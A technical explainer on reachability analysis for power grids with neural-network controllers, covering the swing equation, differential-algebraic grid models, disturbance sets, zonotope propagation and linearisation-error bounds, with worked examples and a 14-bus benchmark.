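# Reachability analysis of power system dynamics with learned controllers

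## What a reachable set proves about a power grid

Reachability analysis computes every state that a dynamic system can reach from a given range of starting states under a given range of disturbances. For a power grid, the states include generator speeds and network voltages, and the disturbances include changes in load and in wind and solar output. Engineers use the result to prove that a model of the grid stays within its operating limits. Such proofs are of particular interest for learned controllers, whose behaviour is hard to judge by inspection.

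### Frequency, inertia and the swing equation

Power grids run mostly on alternating current, which cycles back and forth at a nearly constant frequency of 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in the United States. The large generators in conventional power plants set this frequency. They are synchronous, meaning they turn in step, and their heavy rotors store kinetic energy, which engineers call the grid's inertia. When consumers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the rotors' kinetic energy makes up the difference, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls.

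The swing equation describes this for one generator:

M dω/dt = Pm − Pe − Dω

Here ω is the deviation of the rotor's speed from its nominal value, and t is time. Pm is the mechanical power the turbine delivers to the rotor, and Pe is the electrical power the grid draws from it. M measures inertia, so with a large M, a given imbalance changes the speed slowly. D measures damping, the effects that oppose a deviation, such as motors drawing less power as the frequency drops.

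*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with values for these symbols. Thirty identical generators of 1,000 megawatts (MW) supply a load of 30,000 MW, and one of them fails. Each of the other 29 must now supply about 34.5 MW more than its turbine delivers, so Pm − Pe = −34.5 MW. Each rotor stores about 4,000 megawatt-seconds at 60 Hz. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so near 60 Hz a rotor gives up M = 2 × 4,000 / 60, or about 133 megawatt-seconds, for each hertz it slows. Without damping, the frequency falls by 34.5/133, or about 0.26 Hz, per second. It reaches 59.5 Hz in roughly two seconds, when relays in most of the United States start to cut off customers to save the rest of the system.

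Damping slightly slows the fall in frequency. If load falls by 1.3% for every 1% drop in frequency, D is about 22 MW per hertz for each generator. The equation then gives 2.3 seconds instead of 1.9, and the frequency levels off near 58.5 Hz if no controller acts.

Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*, divide the response to a drop in frequency into three stages. The rotors respond first. Generators then automatically raise their output (primary frequency response), and finally automatic generation control returns the frequency to its nominal value. Solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics (inverter-based resources) do not inherently supply inertia. As they replace conventional plants, the first stage gets shorter and controllers have less time to act.

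### Voltage and transient stability

Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but each bus, a node where lines, generators and loads meet, has its own voltage. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) gives typical limits as a frequency within 0.5 Hz of nominal and a voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal. Outside these limits, protective relays can disconnect equipment, and one disconnection can lead to others until a region blacks out.

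A generator can also fall out of step. Let δ be the angle of the rotor relative to the rest of the grid, so that dδ/dt = ω. For one generator tied to a much larger grid, Pe is proportional to sin δ, and in normal operation δ sits at a small angle where Pe equals Pm. A nearby short circuit can block the flow of power for a fraction of a second. The turbine keeps driving the rotor during that time, so the rotor speeds up and δ grows. Once the fault clears, the larger angle raises Pe above Pm, which slows the rotor. Beyond 90 degrees, however, Pe falls as δ grows, and if δ passes the second angle at which Pe equals Pm, the rotor speeds up again and falls out of step. Transient stability is the ability of the generators to stay in step through a large disturbance.

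### What learned controllers are for

Primary frequency control usually follows a droop law, in which the power a plant injects rises linearly as the frequency drops. Inverters can follow almost any curve, so in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) replaced the line with a small neural network at each bus. Each network turns the local frequency deviation into a power command u(ω), which adds the term −u(ω) to the right-hand side of the swing equation. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate an optimiser that takes the disturbance as an input, then installed the network in the wind turbines of a simulated 33-node microgrid.

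Researchers have proposed learned control for the slower stages too. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, for automatic generation control. On a simulated 140-bus grid, the transformer sets the output of 48 generators from about 700 state variables. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) surveys applications that include voltage control and stability control. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) adds storage management and demand response, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) covers emergency work: switching lines, shifting generation between plants and choosing corrective actions.

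Hardly any learned controllers run on real grids. Shamseldein calls the use of deep reinforcement learning in control rooms "virtually non-existent", and Su and colleagues found real-world use mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

Nobody can check a trained network by reading its weights. An engineer can see from a droop law's single slope how it will respond at any frequency, but the behaviour of a sizeable network depends on thousands of weights, none of which represents a voltage limit or a fault. Good training results are limited evidence of how a controller will behave in other cases, because training covers a finite sample and standard reinforcement learning rewards good performance on average. Cui and colleagues warn that a controller whose trajectories look reasonable in training may destabilise the system in testing.

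The analysis must cover the closed loop, meaning the grid model and its controller together, because each command changes the grid and the grid's response becomes the next measurement. A complete table of the controller's outputs would therefore not be enough. Su and colleagues observe that keeping commands within bounds is easy, but keeping the next state within bounds is hard because the grid responds nonlinearly.

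### Reachable sets, tubes and certificates

Let x be the state of the closed loop. Suppose that it starts somewhere in a set R(0), and that the disturbance u stays inside a bounded set U, within which it may vary over time in any way. Write γ(t; x(0), u) for the state at time t that follows from one particular start and one particular disturbance. The reachable set at time t collects all of these:

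Re(t) = { γ(t; x(0), u) : x(0) in R(0), u(s) in U for all s from 0 to t }

The reachable tube is the union of the reachable sets over a time interval, usually from time 0 to some horizon. If the tube lies inside the set of acceptable states, no allowed disturbance can push the model past a limit before the horizon.

The reachable set for the single generator above can be computed by hand. If the frequency starts anywhere within 0.02 Hz of 60 Hz and the power shortfall varies between 20 and 34.5 MW, the reachable set after two seconds is the interval from 59.55 to 59.76 Hz. The tube over those two seconds runs from 59.55 to 60.02 Hz. All of it lies above 59.5 Hz, so no customer loses power in that time. After three seconds the lower end of the reachable set has dropped to 59.38 Hz, so the analysis no longer guarantees that every customer keeps power.

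Full grid models couple differential equations for the machines to algebraic equations for the electrical network. Formal analysis of their nonlinear dynamics is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Althoff (2022) therefore concludes in *Benchmarks for the Formal Verification of Power Systems* that exact reachable sets cannot be computed for this class of system. Programs instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one and is usually larger. They typically carry a simple shape, such as a zonotope, forward in short time steps. If the controller is a neural network, they must also enclose every command it could issue.

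The over-approximation is enough to prove safety. If it contains no unsafe state up to the horizon, then neither does the exact tube inside it, so no trajectory reaches an unsafe state in that time. This proof, called a certificate, holds only for the stated horizon, model and disturbances. It no longer applies if a fault falls outside U or a generator behaves differently from its equations.

For transient stability, Althoff instead requires the whole reachable set to be back inside the set of initial states at some time after the fault clears. This is stricter than requiring the generators to end up synchronized, but the same argument can then be repeated from that time, so the proof extends past the end of the computation as long as no second fault occurs.

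If the computed tube crosses a limit, however, that does not prove that the model can cross it. Suppose damping is left out of the generator example to simplify the calculation. The lower bound becomes a straight line that is still below every possible trajectory, so the result is a valid over-approximation. After two seconds the line is at 59.46 Hz, below the 59.5 Hz limit, although no trajectory of the model has crossed that limit. The amount by which the computed set exceeds the exact one is its conservatism. Someone who has only the computed set cannot distinguish this false alarm from the three-second case, in which the model really can fall too low. Althoff gives the same warning for whole grids in *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets*. If the over-approximation is too large, a system that meets every specification may remain unverified.

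### Why simulation does not settle the question

Grid operators mostly rely on time-domain simulation, which steps a model forward from one starting state under one disturbance. According to Albustami and colleagues, an operator picks a handful of contingencies, such as the loss of a plant, and checks whether frequency and voltage stay within bounds. This test is also one-sided, but in the opposite direction, because one simulated trajectory that breaks a limit proves the model unsafe, while a thousand that stay within it leave infinitely many untried. *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that a search that finds no counterexample is therefore inconclusive.

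Simulating only the extremes, with every combination of the smallest and largest value of each uncertain quantity, takes 2^(n+m+o) runs for n state variables, m inputs and o parameters. Althoff's 30-bus benchmark has 18 uncertain initial values, so it needs 262,144 runs even without uncertainty in load or parameters.

Worse, the extreme runs do not bound the rest, because grid dynamics are not monotone. In a monotone system, raising a starting value or a disturbance never lowers later values, so extreme inputs produce extreme outcomes. The frequency equation alone is monotone, so two trajectories were enough to fix the interval in the example. The system is no longer monotone when the rotor angle is included. A higher speed increases the angle, but a larger angle increases Pe, which reduces the speed, and the rotor swings back and forth like a pendulum.

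The benchmark machine of Zhang and colleagues is a linearised generator that swings about once a second with little damping. If it starts at rest under a constant power disturbance of the largest allowed size, its angle overshoots to almost twice the value at which it would finally settle. If the disturbance reverses at the top of that swing, half a second in, the angle reaches nearly four times the settling value on the other side. This larger swing occurs because the disturbance moves in time with the rotor, so no run that holds the disturbance at one extreme will reveal it. A reachable set includes this case because the disturbance can vary freely within U.

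Computing a reachable set can also be faster than simulation. Althoff reports that on the 14-bus and 30-bus test grids, it was orders of magnitude faster than simulating every corner of the initial set.

### Why a proof of stability is not enough

Direct methods for proving that a grid is stable are older than reachability analysis. They rely on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory until the system comes to rest. With such a function, an engineer can identify a region of states from which the grid always returns to its operating point, without simulation. Such functions are hard to find, and Althoff notes that researchers have found them only for simplified dynamics.

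The approach has worked well for learned controllers. Cui and colleagues proved that their swing-equation model returns to equilibrium under any controller whose output rises with the local frequency deviation and is zero when the deviation is zero, as long as the angles of neighbouring buses start less than 90 degrees apart. They then built neural networks that have this property whatever their weights. The guarantee holds for most grid layouts and parameters, so it is broader than a reachability certificate for one specific model.

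But a grid can break its limits on the way back to equilibrium. In a benchmark with a single generator tied to a large grid, Althoff verified that the generator settles into a small region around equilibrium from any state within 0.7 radians and 0.7 radians per second of it. Yet a rotor that starts from rest at the edge of that range swings through the equilibrium angle about 1.5 Hz away from nominal speed, three times the half-hertz band. This swing would pass the direct methods developed for power systems, which test only whether the system eventually settles. Similarly, Kamal and colleagues built a Lyapunov condition into the training of their network to secure stability, but had to check the frequency limits by simulation. With several machines in the microgrid, they report deviations close to the limits, which is weaker than a proof that the frequency stays inside them.

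Barrier certificates, which are closely related to Lyapunov functions, do deal with limits. The engineer looks for a function whose zero level separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that such a function can guarantee safety for all time, whereas a reachable tube usually covers only a finite time horizon. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the search may fail to find a function even when the system is safe. Reachability analysis does not need this search, and Althoff argues that it can run automatically without expert knowledge. It has rarely been applied to actively controlled grids, though. The earlier studies of full grid models that Albustami and colleagues review all covered open-loop or passively controlled grids.

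## The grid model and the set of disturbances

Every reachability computation starts from a model of the grid and a set of disturbances, and both limit what a certificate can cover. A model without bus voltages, for example, cannot support a proof about voltage limits.

### Differential and algebraic equations

A rotor needs a second or more to change speed noticeably, but the voltages in the network adjust within a small fraction of a second. Stability studies therefore usually treat the network as adjusting instantly. This gives a set of differential-algebraic equations (DAE):

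dx/dt = f(x, y, u)

0 = g(x, y, u)

The model specifies a rate of change for each dynamic variable in x, so these variables cannot jump. It specifies none for the algebraic variables y, which take whatever values solve the second equation at that moment. The inputs u come from outside the model.

In Althoff's benchmarks, each generator has three dynamic variables: its rotor angle, its speed and its mechanical power Pm. The speed follows the swing equation. The mechanical power follows the governor, a device that opens the turbine's valve as the speed drops:

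T dPm/dt = Pc − Pm − ω/R

Pc is the commanded power, T is the governor's response time, and ω is again the speed deviation. A smaller R makes the governor react more strongly.

The algebraic variables are mainly the voltage V at each bus and its phase angle θ, which measures how far the bus is ahead of a reference bus in the alternating cycle. The equations g require the power entering each bus to equal the power leaving it. On a line without losses, the power flowing from bus i to bus j is

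Pij = Vi Vj sin(θi − θj) / Xij

where Xij is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Similar equations balance reactive power, which flows back and forth between sources and loads in each cycle and strongly affects voltage. The 30-bus benchmark has 18 dynamic variables, 59 algebraic variables and 66 inputs.

A learned controller sets some of these inputs, such as Pc for a conventional plant or the power that an inverter injects, and the remaining inputs are disturbances. If a command changes the network's power balance directly, it appears in g and the voltages respond at once. Albustami and colleagues pass such commands through a short lag, with a time constant of 0.02 seconds for voltage and 0.05 seconds for frequency, which turns each command into a dynamic variable. Their certificate therefore applies to a grid that has these lags installed.

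### The index-1 condition

The model can only predict anything if x and u determine y. The index-1 condition ensures this. It requires the Jacobian ∂g/∂y, the matrix of sensitivities of the balance equations to the algebraic variables, to be invertible. Small changes then satisfy

Δy = −(∂g/∂y)⁻¹ (∂g/∂x Δx + ∂g/∂u Δu)

The form has this name because differentiating g once with respect to time yields a differential equation for y. According to Althoff, almost all power systems fit this form.

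The condition can fail when the grid is under stress. Suppose a source with a voltage of 1 supplies a load P through a reactance of 0.5, all in per-unit values (multiples of a chosen base), and the load draws no reactive power. The balance equations then give the voltage at the load:

V² = (1 + √(1 − P²)) / 2

At a load of 0.6 the voltage is 0.949, and at 0.8 it is 0.894. At a load of 1 the voltage is 0.707 and the Jacobian is singular, and for any larger load the equations have no solution. Engineers call this voltage collapse. At loads below 1 the equations also have a second solution with a much lower voltage (0.316 at a load of 0.6), so the index-1 condition makes y unique only near a known solution.

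Computations become difficult before the Jacobian becomes singular, because y becomes very sensitive to x. In a 14-bus test, Althoff disconnected the largest power plant for 0.323 seconds, the longest outage after which a single simulation still returned to the original operating point. After the plant reconnected, this sensitivity made the computed set grow without limit.

The condition also assumes that f and g are smooth, but real equipment switches between modes. *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (Odunlami, Netto and Susuki, 2025) lists transformers that change their voltage ratio in steps, capacitor banks that connect and disconnect, and inverters that change mode during a fault. A hybrid model represents such equipment with separate equations for each mode and rules for moving between modes. Albustami and colleagues simulate the loss of a generator by switching models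 at that moment, but they leave out hard limits and deadbands (ranges in which a device does not respond) and choose scenarios that avoid them. Their proofs therefore do not cover a transient in which a voltage regulator reaches its limit.

### What simpler models lose

Many studies simplify the DAE before they analyse it. Kron reduction removes buses without generators. It works if every load behaves like a fixed impedance, because the currents are then a linear function of the voltages, I = YV, where the matrix Y describes the lines and loads. With k for the buses to keep and r for those to remove, the smaller network has the matrix

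Yreduced = Ykk − Ykr Yrr⁻¹ Yrk

The reduced model has no algebraic equations, only differential equations for the generators. It also omits the voltages at the removed buses and separate inputs for any wind or solar plants there. Albustami and colleagues criticise earlier work on safe grid control for using such models, because a method cannot enforce a limit on a voltage that the model does not contain.

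Suppose two generators hold their voltages at 1 per unit and are joined through an unloaded bus by lines with per-unit reactances of 0.2 and 0.3. Kron reduction removes the bus and combines the lines into one with reactance 0.5, which carries the same power. If the generators' angles are 60 degrees apart, the voltage at the removed bus is 0.87, below the usual limit of 0.95, but the reduced model has no variable for that voltage.

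The DC power-flow approximation keeps all the buses but fixes every voltage at 1, ignores losses and reactive power, and replaces the sine with the angle itself:

Pij = (θi − θj) / Xij

The DC approximation is named for its resemblance to a direct-current circuit. It overstates the power flow by about 5% at an angle of 30 degrees, and the error matters more at large angles. The true flow peaks at 90 degrees, which is why a generator can fall out of step. In the approximation, the flow keeps growing with the angle, so the grid always pulls the rotor back. A proof of transient stability in this model would be worthless, because the model cannot lose stability in this way.

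Linearisation replaces f and g with their tangents at an operating point. With subscripts for partial derivatives, so that fx means ∂f/∂x, eliminating Δy gives

dΔx/dt = (fx − fy gy⁻¹ gx) Δx + (fu − fy gy⁻¹ gu) Δu

The formula for Δy still gives the voltages, but only as linear estimates. In the single-load example, the tangent at a load of 0.6 predicts a voltage of 0.87 at a load of 1, where the true value is 0.71. It also predicts voltages for loads that the line cannot supply.

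*A Method to Study the Effect of Renewable Resource Variability* (Chen and Domínguez-García, 2012) linearises a grid along its forecast trajectory. This is reasonable for small disturbances. In the paper's 39-bus test, the linear model stayed close to the nonlinear one for variations of up to about 30% in one plant's output. Althoff objects that sets computed from a purely linear model are no longer over-approximations, so they cannot be used to prove anything about the original equations. Adding a bound on the linearisation error solves this problem but makes the set larger.

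### Intervals, ellipsoids and zonotopes

A disturbance set usually bounds the net injection at each bus, which is renewable output minus load. The simplest choice is an interval around a forecast. Chen and Domínguez-García let the wind speed or sunlight at each plant differ from its forecast by up to a fixed margin. The intervals form a box that contains every combination of values, including one wind farm at its maximum while its neighbour is at its minimum.

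Their method for computing reachable sets works with ellipsoids, so they enclose the box in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it:

{ Δw : Δwᵀ Q⁻¹ Δw ≤ 1 }

Δw lists the deviations from the forecast, and the matrix Q fixes the ellipsoid's size and shape. This description is compact, but the ellipsoid must extend beyond the faces of the box to contain its corners. With two plants and a margin of 10 MW each, it is a circle with a radius of about 14 MW, so the analysis must allow for a single plant being off by 14 MW. With n equal margins the factor is √n, so with 100 plants the analysis must allow for a single plant being off by ten times its margin.

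A zonotope can represent the box exactly. It has a centre c and segment vectors g1 to gp, and contains the points

c + β1 g1 + … + βp gp, with each β between −1 and 1

A box needs one segment vector per plant. Additional vectors can describe plants whose output varies together. Suppose two neighbouring wind farms can each deviate by up to 10 MW, of which 8 MW comes from weather they share. The segment vectors (8, 8), (2, 0) and (0, 2) describe this. The difference between the two deviations can reach only 4 MW, compared with 20 MW in the box, which tightens the bounds on power flows between the farms. The total can still reach 20 MW, so the worst case for frequency hardly changes.

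The location of a disturbance can matter as much as its size. Li and Zhang (2018), in *Reachable Set Calculation and Analysis of Microgrids with Power-electronic-interfaced Renewables and Loads*, used zonotopes to bound solar output and load in a small local grid. When one solar unit's output could vary by 25%, the deviation in a state variable of its reactive-power controller ranged from −184% to +350% after 1.5 seconds. The same variable at another solar unit deviated by less than 4%, a difference that a single bound on total solar output would not capture.

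### Bounded sets and probabilistic forecasts

Forecasters usually give probabilities, but reachability analysis covers every disturbance in the set, however unlikely, and none outside it. The same set can therefore include disturbances too unlikely to matter and omit plausible ones.

Suppose 100 wind farms have independent, normally distributed forecast errors, each within 1 MW 95% of the time. A box built from these intervals allows a total error of up to 100 MW, although the actual total stays within about 10 MW 95% of the time. The chance that all 100 errors lie inside their intervals is 0.6%, so the certificate's assumptions would almost never hold. To raise that chance to 95%, the analyst would have to widen each interval to about 1.8 MW, which would make the bound on the total error even more pessimistic.

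The box looks more sensible if a single weather front can cause all the errors, because a total error of 100 MW is then realistic. With a bounded set, the analyst does not need to know how the errors are correlated. If the disturbance stays in the set over the whole horizon with probability p, the certificate also guarantees that the model stays safe with probability at least p. Li and Zhang mention probabilistic zonotopes as a more accurate description of uncertainty, but an analysis that uses probabilities to exclude unlikely disturbances no longer proves safety for all disturbances.

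### How fast the disturbance may vary

Within the same bounds, a disturbance might keep one unknown value throughout, change at a limited rate, or vary arbitrarily, including sudden jumps. Which of these the analysis assumes can affect the result more than the width of the bounds.

As with the benchmark machine of Zhang and colleagues, a disturbance that reverses in time with the rotor's swings makes them much larger than a constant one does, and limiting how fast the disturbance can change removes most of this effect. In an example from Chen and Domínguez-García, a generator feeds a large grid whose voltage can vary between 0.9 and 1.1. If the voltage can switch between these extremes in time with the swings, the swings in the linearised model build up to 4.4 times the shift in angle that a permanent voltage change of 0.1 would eventually cause. If the voltage needs ten seconds to cross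 its range, it hardly changes during one swing, and the angle moves by less than 1.1 times that shift.

Load and wind power are unlikely to vary in time with a rotor's swings, because customers switch appliances on and off without regard to the rotor and a wind turbine's inertia smooths out gusts. Assuming that they vary arbitrarily is therefore safe but often pessimistic. The assumption is more realistic for an inverter whose controller responds to frequency, because its output does move in time with the rotor.

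The same assumption causes problems if an analyst cuts a grid into parts and treats the voltages at the cuts as free disturbances. When Althoff split the 14-bus grid in two, the reachable set exploded after 0.27 seconds. It included oscillations that cannot occur in the intact grid, because the voltages at the cut points actually depend on the generators on both sides.

*Reachability analysis of linear dynamic systems* presents a method for linear models with constant, arbitrary or rate-limited inputs. The method also identifies the input that produces each extreme, so an engineer can judge whether that input is plausible. The dissertation *Advances to the dynamic analysis of power converter-based systems under uncertainty* applies a similar method to a ship's power system with pulsed loads, where sudden changes are realistic.

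The bounds can also change over time. In one of Althoff's 14-bus benchmarks, two buses each receive renewable power that rises from zero to between 0.04 and 0.06 per unit over five seconds. The power can jump around within its range, which widens as the forecast becomes less certain. Even after five seconds, the combined power at the two buses can differ from the middle of its range by at most 0.02 per unit, less than 1% of the 2.4 per unit commanded from conventional plants.

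### A bound that allows 4,000 times the load

An analyst can limit how fast a load changes by making the load a state of the model and its rate of change the bounded input. Albustami and colleagues extend this to higher derivatives of the load because their safety filter, which corrects a controller's commands, depends on those derivatives. For the voltage limits in a four-generator test grid, they use the load and its first three derivatives as states and the fourth derivative as the input.

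They took the bound on this input from a smooth ramp that raises every load by 5% in 0.2 seconds. With load measured in multiples of its nominal value, the fourth derivative of this ramp peaks at about 19,500 per s⁴. It also changes sign three times during the ramp, so its effects largely cancel and the load rises by only 5%. The bound limits the size of the fourth derivative but does not require these sign changes. If the derivative stays at its peak for t seconds, starting from a steady load, the load increases by

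19,500 t⁴ / 24

times its nominal value. After 0.2 seconds the increase is already 1.3 times the nominal load, and after 1.5 seconds, the length of the study, it is about 4,100 times. The lower derivatives have limits too, but the chain of states enforces them only at the start. When Albustami and colleagues sampled loads from this set, the power-flow equations had no solution after a single time step.

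They therefore verified a forecast tube, a narrow band around a planned load profile:

w(t) = wnominal(t) + δ(t)

The deviation δ and each of its derivatives have their own limits, chosen to keep the load within 1% of nominal around the profile. The ramp was also gentler, at 2%. With these restrictions, reachability analysis certified the voltages in the four-generator grid for 1.5 seconds and the generator speeds in a 39-bus grid for 2.5 seconds. The speeds stayed within 0.1 Hz of nominal, well within the 0.5 Hz limit, so a somewhat wider load tube might also pass.

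Albustami and colleagues defend this choice by noting that utilities also assess safety against errors around a forecast. But the certificate does not cover the original 5% ramp, the loss of a power plant, a cloud that cuts solar output by more than the tube allows, or even the same 2% ramp at a slightly different time. In the four-generator case the ramp takes 0.4 seconds, and if it starts 0.1 seconds late, the load differs from the forecast by up to 1.1% of nominal and leaves the tube. An operator relying on the certificate would have to check that the actual load stays inside the tube, and would have no guarantee once it leaves.

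## Propagating zonotopes through the nonlinear grid equations

Given a model and a disturbance set, a program can carry a set of states forward in time in hundreds of short steps, much as a simulation does with a single state. The set needs a shape that requires little computation and does not grow at every step. Zonotopes have both properties when the model is linear. Grid equations are nonlinear, so the program must also bound everything a linear model leaves out.

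### Operations on zonotopes

A zonotope with centre c and segment vectors g1 to gp can be written as (c; g1, …, gp). Two operations do most of the work. A linear map multiplies every point by a matrix M, for which it is enough to multiply the centre and the segment vectors:

M (c; g1, …, gp) = (Mc; Mg1, …, Mgp)

Set addition, or the Minkowski sum, adds every point of one set to every point of another. The centres add up, and the two lists of segment vectors become one:

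(c; g1, …, gp) ⊕ (d; h1, …, hq) = (c + d; g1, …, gp, h1, …, hq)

Both operations are exact, and both stay cheap in many dimensions. A box in 15 dimensions has 32,768 corners but only 15 segment vectors.

However, every addition lengthens the list of segment vectors. Althoff defines the order of a zonotope as p/n, the number of segment vectors divided by the number of dimensions. If each step adds 15 vectors to a 15-dimensional set, the order grows by one per step and the computation gradually slows down, so programs set a maximum order. When a zonotope exceeds it, they commonly keep the long vectors and replace the short ones with a box that contains their sum.

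Suppose a zonotope in the plane has the segment vectors (4, 1), (−1, 3), (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.1). The three short vectors together reach at most 0.4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.5) can replace them. The new zonotope has one vector fewer and still contains the old one. It has the same width along each axis, but its corners lie outside the old zonotope.

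### The wrapping effect

Such corners matter little if the set is enclosed only once, but when a program encloses the whole set in a simple shape at every step, each enclosure contains the excess of all the earlier ones. The resulting growth of the enclosures is called the wrapping effect.

When a rotor swings without damping, each trajectory on a plot of its angle against its suitably scaled speed is a circle, so a set of states rotates about the centre without changing size. If the set starts as a square from −1 to 1 on both axes, then after an eighth of an oscillation it has turned by 45 degrees and its corners reach out to √2. A program that can store only upright boxes must use a box from −√2 to √2 on both axes. Each further eighth widens the box by the same factor, so after one full oscillation it is (√2)⁸ = 16 times its original width, although the exact set is back where it began.

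Shorter time steps make this worse. A turn by an angle φ widens the box by a factor of cos φ + sin φ. This factor is closer to 1 for smaller angles, but it applies more often. The box grows about 200-fold in one oscillation with steps of 10 degrees, and about 480-fold with steps of 1 degree.

The box method fails even when the oscillations are damped. With the default parameters of Althoff's benchmarks, a generator tied to a large grid swings about 2.4 times a second, and each swing is about a third smaller than the one before. If the computed set were enclosed in a new box eight times per swing, it would still grow about elevenfold per swing, while every real trajectory settled down.

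A zonotope avoids the wrapping effect because the linear map acts directly on its segment vectors. After eight rotations of 45 degrees, (1, 0) and (0, 1) return to their original positions and the set has not grown. Order reduction brings back some of the wrapping effect, but only for the short vectors it replaces with a box.

### One step of a linear model

For a linear model dx/dt = Ax + u, with u anywhere in a set U, one step of length r gives

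R(t + r) = e^(Ar) R(t) ⊕ P(r)

The matrix e^(Ar) maps each state to the state r seconds later if there is no input. P(r) contains every displacement the input could cause in that time, however it varies within U. The program computes both from the first few terms of a Taylor series and adds a bound on the remaining terms, so cutting off the series cannot make the set too small.

This formula covers only the end of each step, and a frequency could dip below its limit and recover in between. To cover the whole interval, Althoff first encloses the sets at the start and end of the step in one zonotope. That would be enough if trajectories were straight lines and no input acted, so Althoff then enlarges the zonotope by a margin for curvature and by P(r). For the circular swing, a 45-degree arc bulges beyond the straight line between its ends by 7.6% of the radius. With a step of 0.005 seconds,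 the bulge for a benchmark generator is less than 0.1% of the radius.

### The linearisation error

At every time step, Althoff's algorithm replaces the grid's differential equations f and balance equations g with a new linear model plus a bounded error. The linear model therefore stays close to the reachable set even when a fault drives the grid far from its operating point.

The tangent should touch the curve near the middle of the region that the set will cross during the step. The algorithm estimates where the centre c of the current set will be after half a step:

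x\* = c + (r/2) f(c, yc, uc)

Here yc and uc are the centres of the algebraic variables and the inputs. Setting u\* = uc and solving g(x\*, y\*, u\*) = 0 gives the matching voltages y\*.

Let ν be the deviation of (x, y, u) from this point. In each equation, the tangent leaves out exactly

½ νᵀ H(ξ) ν

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and ξ is a point somewhere between the point of linearisation and the actual state. The position of ξ is unknown, so the algorithm bounds this expression over every ξ and every ν that the set allows. Write ef for the resulting errors in f and eg for those in g. Solving the balance equations for Δy works as it does in a purely linear model, except that the result gains the term −gy⁻¹ eg. The equation for the dynamic variables then becomes

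dx/dt = f(x\*, y\*, u\*) + (fx − fy gy⁻¹ gx) Δx + (fu − fy gy⁻¹ gu) Δu + L

L = ef − fy gy⁻¹ eg

L is the linearisation error. The algorithm treats it as one more disturbance, which makes the result an over-approximation for the original nonlinear equations.

L depends on how far the set spreads during the step, and the spread depends on L. Althoff's algorithm therefore starts with a guess. It takes the error from the previous step, enlarges it by a user-chosen factor, and propagates the set as if this were the true bound. It then recovers the voltages from the formula for Δy and computes the error again over the whole resulting set. If the new error lies inside the guess, the guess was valid, because a trajectory could leave the computed set only if its error exceeded the guess while it was still inside the set, which the check rules out. If the new error does not lie inside the guess, the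 algorithm enlarges the guess and repeats the step.

For example, suppose dx/dt = kx² with k = 10, x starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. The tangent to kx² at x = 0 is flat, so the whole right-hand side is linearisation error.

- With a guess of 0.1, x could reach 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11. The error there is 10 × 0.11² = 0.121, which is more than the guess.
- With a guess of 0.15, x could reach 0.115. The error there is 0.132, which is less than the guess, so the bound is valid.

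The algorithm then computes the final set with the recomputed error of 0.132, which gives an upper end of 0.1132, compared with the exact value of 0.1111.

Now let k be 30. A guess of L allows x to reach 0.1 + 0.1L, where the error is 0.3(1 + L)². This is larger than L for every L, so no guess passes the check, even though the exact solution reaches only 0.143. If the step is halved, a guess of 0.5 passes. In Althoff's algorithm, when the error exceeds a maximum set by the user, the user must either shorten the step or split the set into smaller ones.

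Splitting helps because the error grows with the square of the set's width. For a generator that delivers 5 sin δ per unit, the error is up to 0.010 for angles within 0.1 radians of 0.3, and up to 0.048, almost five times as much, for angles within 0.2 radians. A method that works well for a small set of starting states can therefore fail for one twice as wide.

### What a step costs

Althoff gives the complexity of bounding the linearisation error as O(n⁵) and that of everything else as O(n³), where n is the total number of dynamic and algebraic variables. Doubling the size of a grid therefore requires about 32 times as much computation for the error bound and about 8 times as much for the rest.

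The high power of n comes from the quadratic expression for the error. Each pair of segment vectors adds a term, so a zonotope with 100 segment vectors turns into one with 5,150. If the number of vectors is proportional to n, there are about n² pairs, and each pair takes about n² multiplications in each of n equations. In Althoff's tests, this calculation took around 90% of the computing time.

### The loss of the largest plant in a 14-bus grid

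Althoff tested the algorithm on a five-generator version of the IEEE 14-bus grid, a standard test case. The model has 15 dynamic and 27 algebraic variables. In the initial set, each rotor angle lies within 0.005 radians of its steady value, each speed within 0.1 radians per second (0.016 Hz), and each turbine's output within 0.001 per unit.

After 0.1 seconds, the largest plant disconnects from the grid for 0.03 seconds, as it might in a short circuit. It normally supplies 2.0 of the 2.4 per unit that conventional plants produce. Without a load, its rotor speeds up by about 15 Hz per second, so it reconnects at roughly 0.45 Hz above nominal. The analysis continues until the whole reachable set is back inside the initial set, Althoff's criterion for transient stability.

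The set returned after 4.0 seconds of model time, which indicates that it was fairly tight. Swings in this model shrink by a factor of e about every 1.06 seconds, so even a single trajectory needs about 3.5 seconds to get from 0.45 Hz to 0.016 Hz. A set with much excess would have taken far longer to fit, or would never have fit. The criterion does not limit frequency or voltage along the way, but the computation also produces the reachable tube, which an engineer can check against frequency and voltage limits.

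The analysis took 1,536 seconds, or about 26 minutes. Computing the linearisation error separately for two parts of the grid cut this to 853 seconds. Althoff puts a single simulation at about 1.5 seconds, so simulating from all 32,768 corners of the initial set would take almost 14 hours.

The proof covers a mild disturbance. The outage affects a known plant, starts at a known moment and lasts less than two AC cycles. The initial set is narrow, and renewable injections and loads stay constant.

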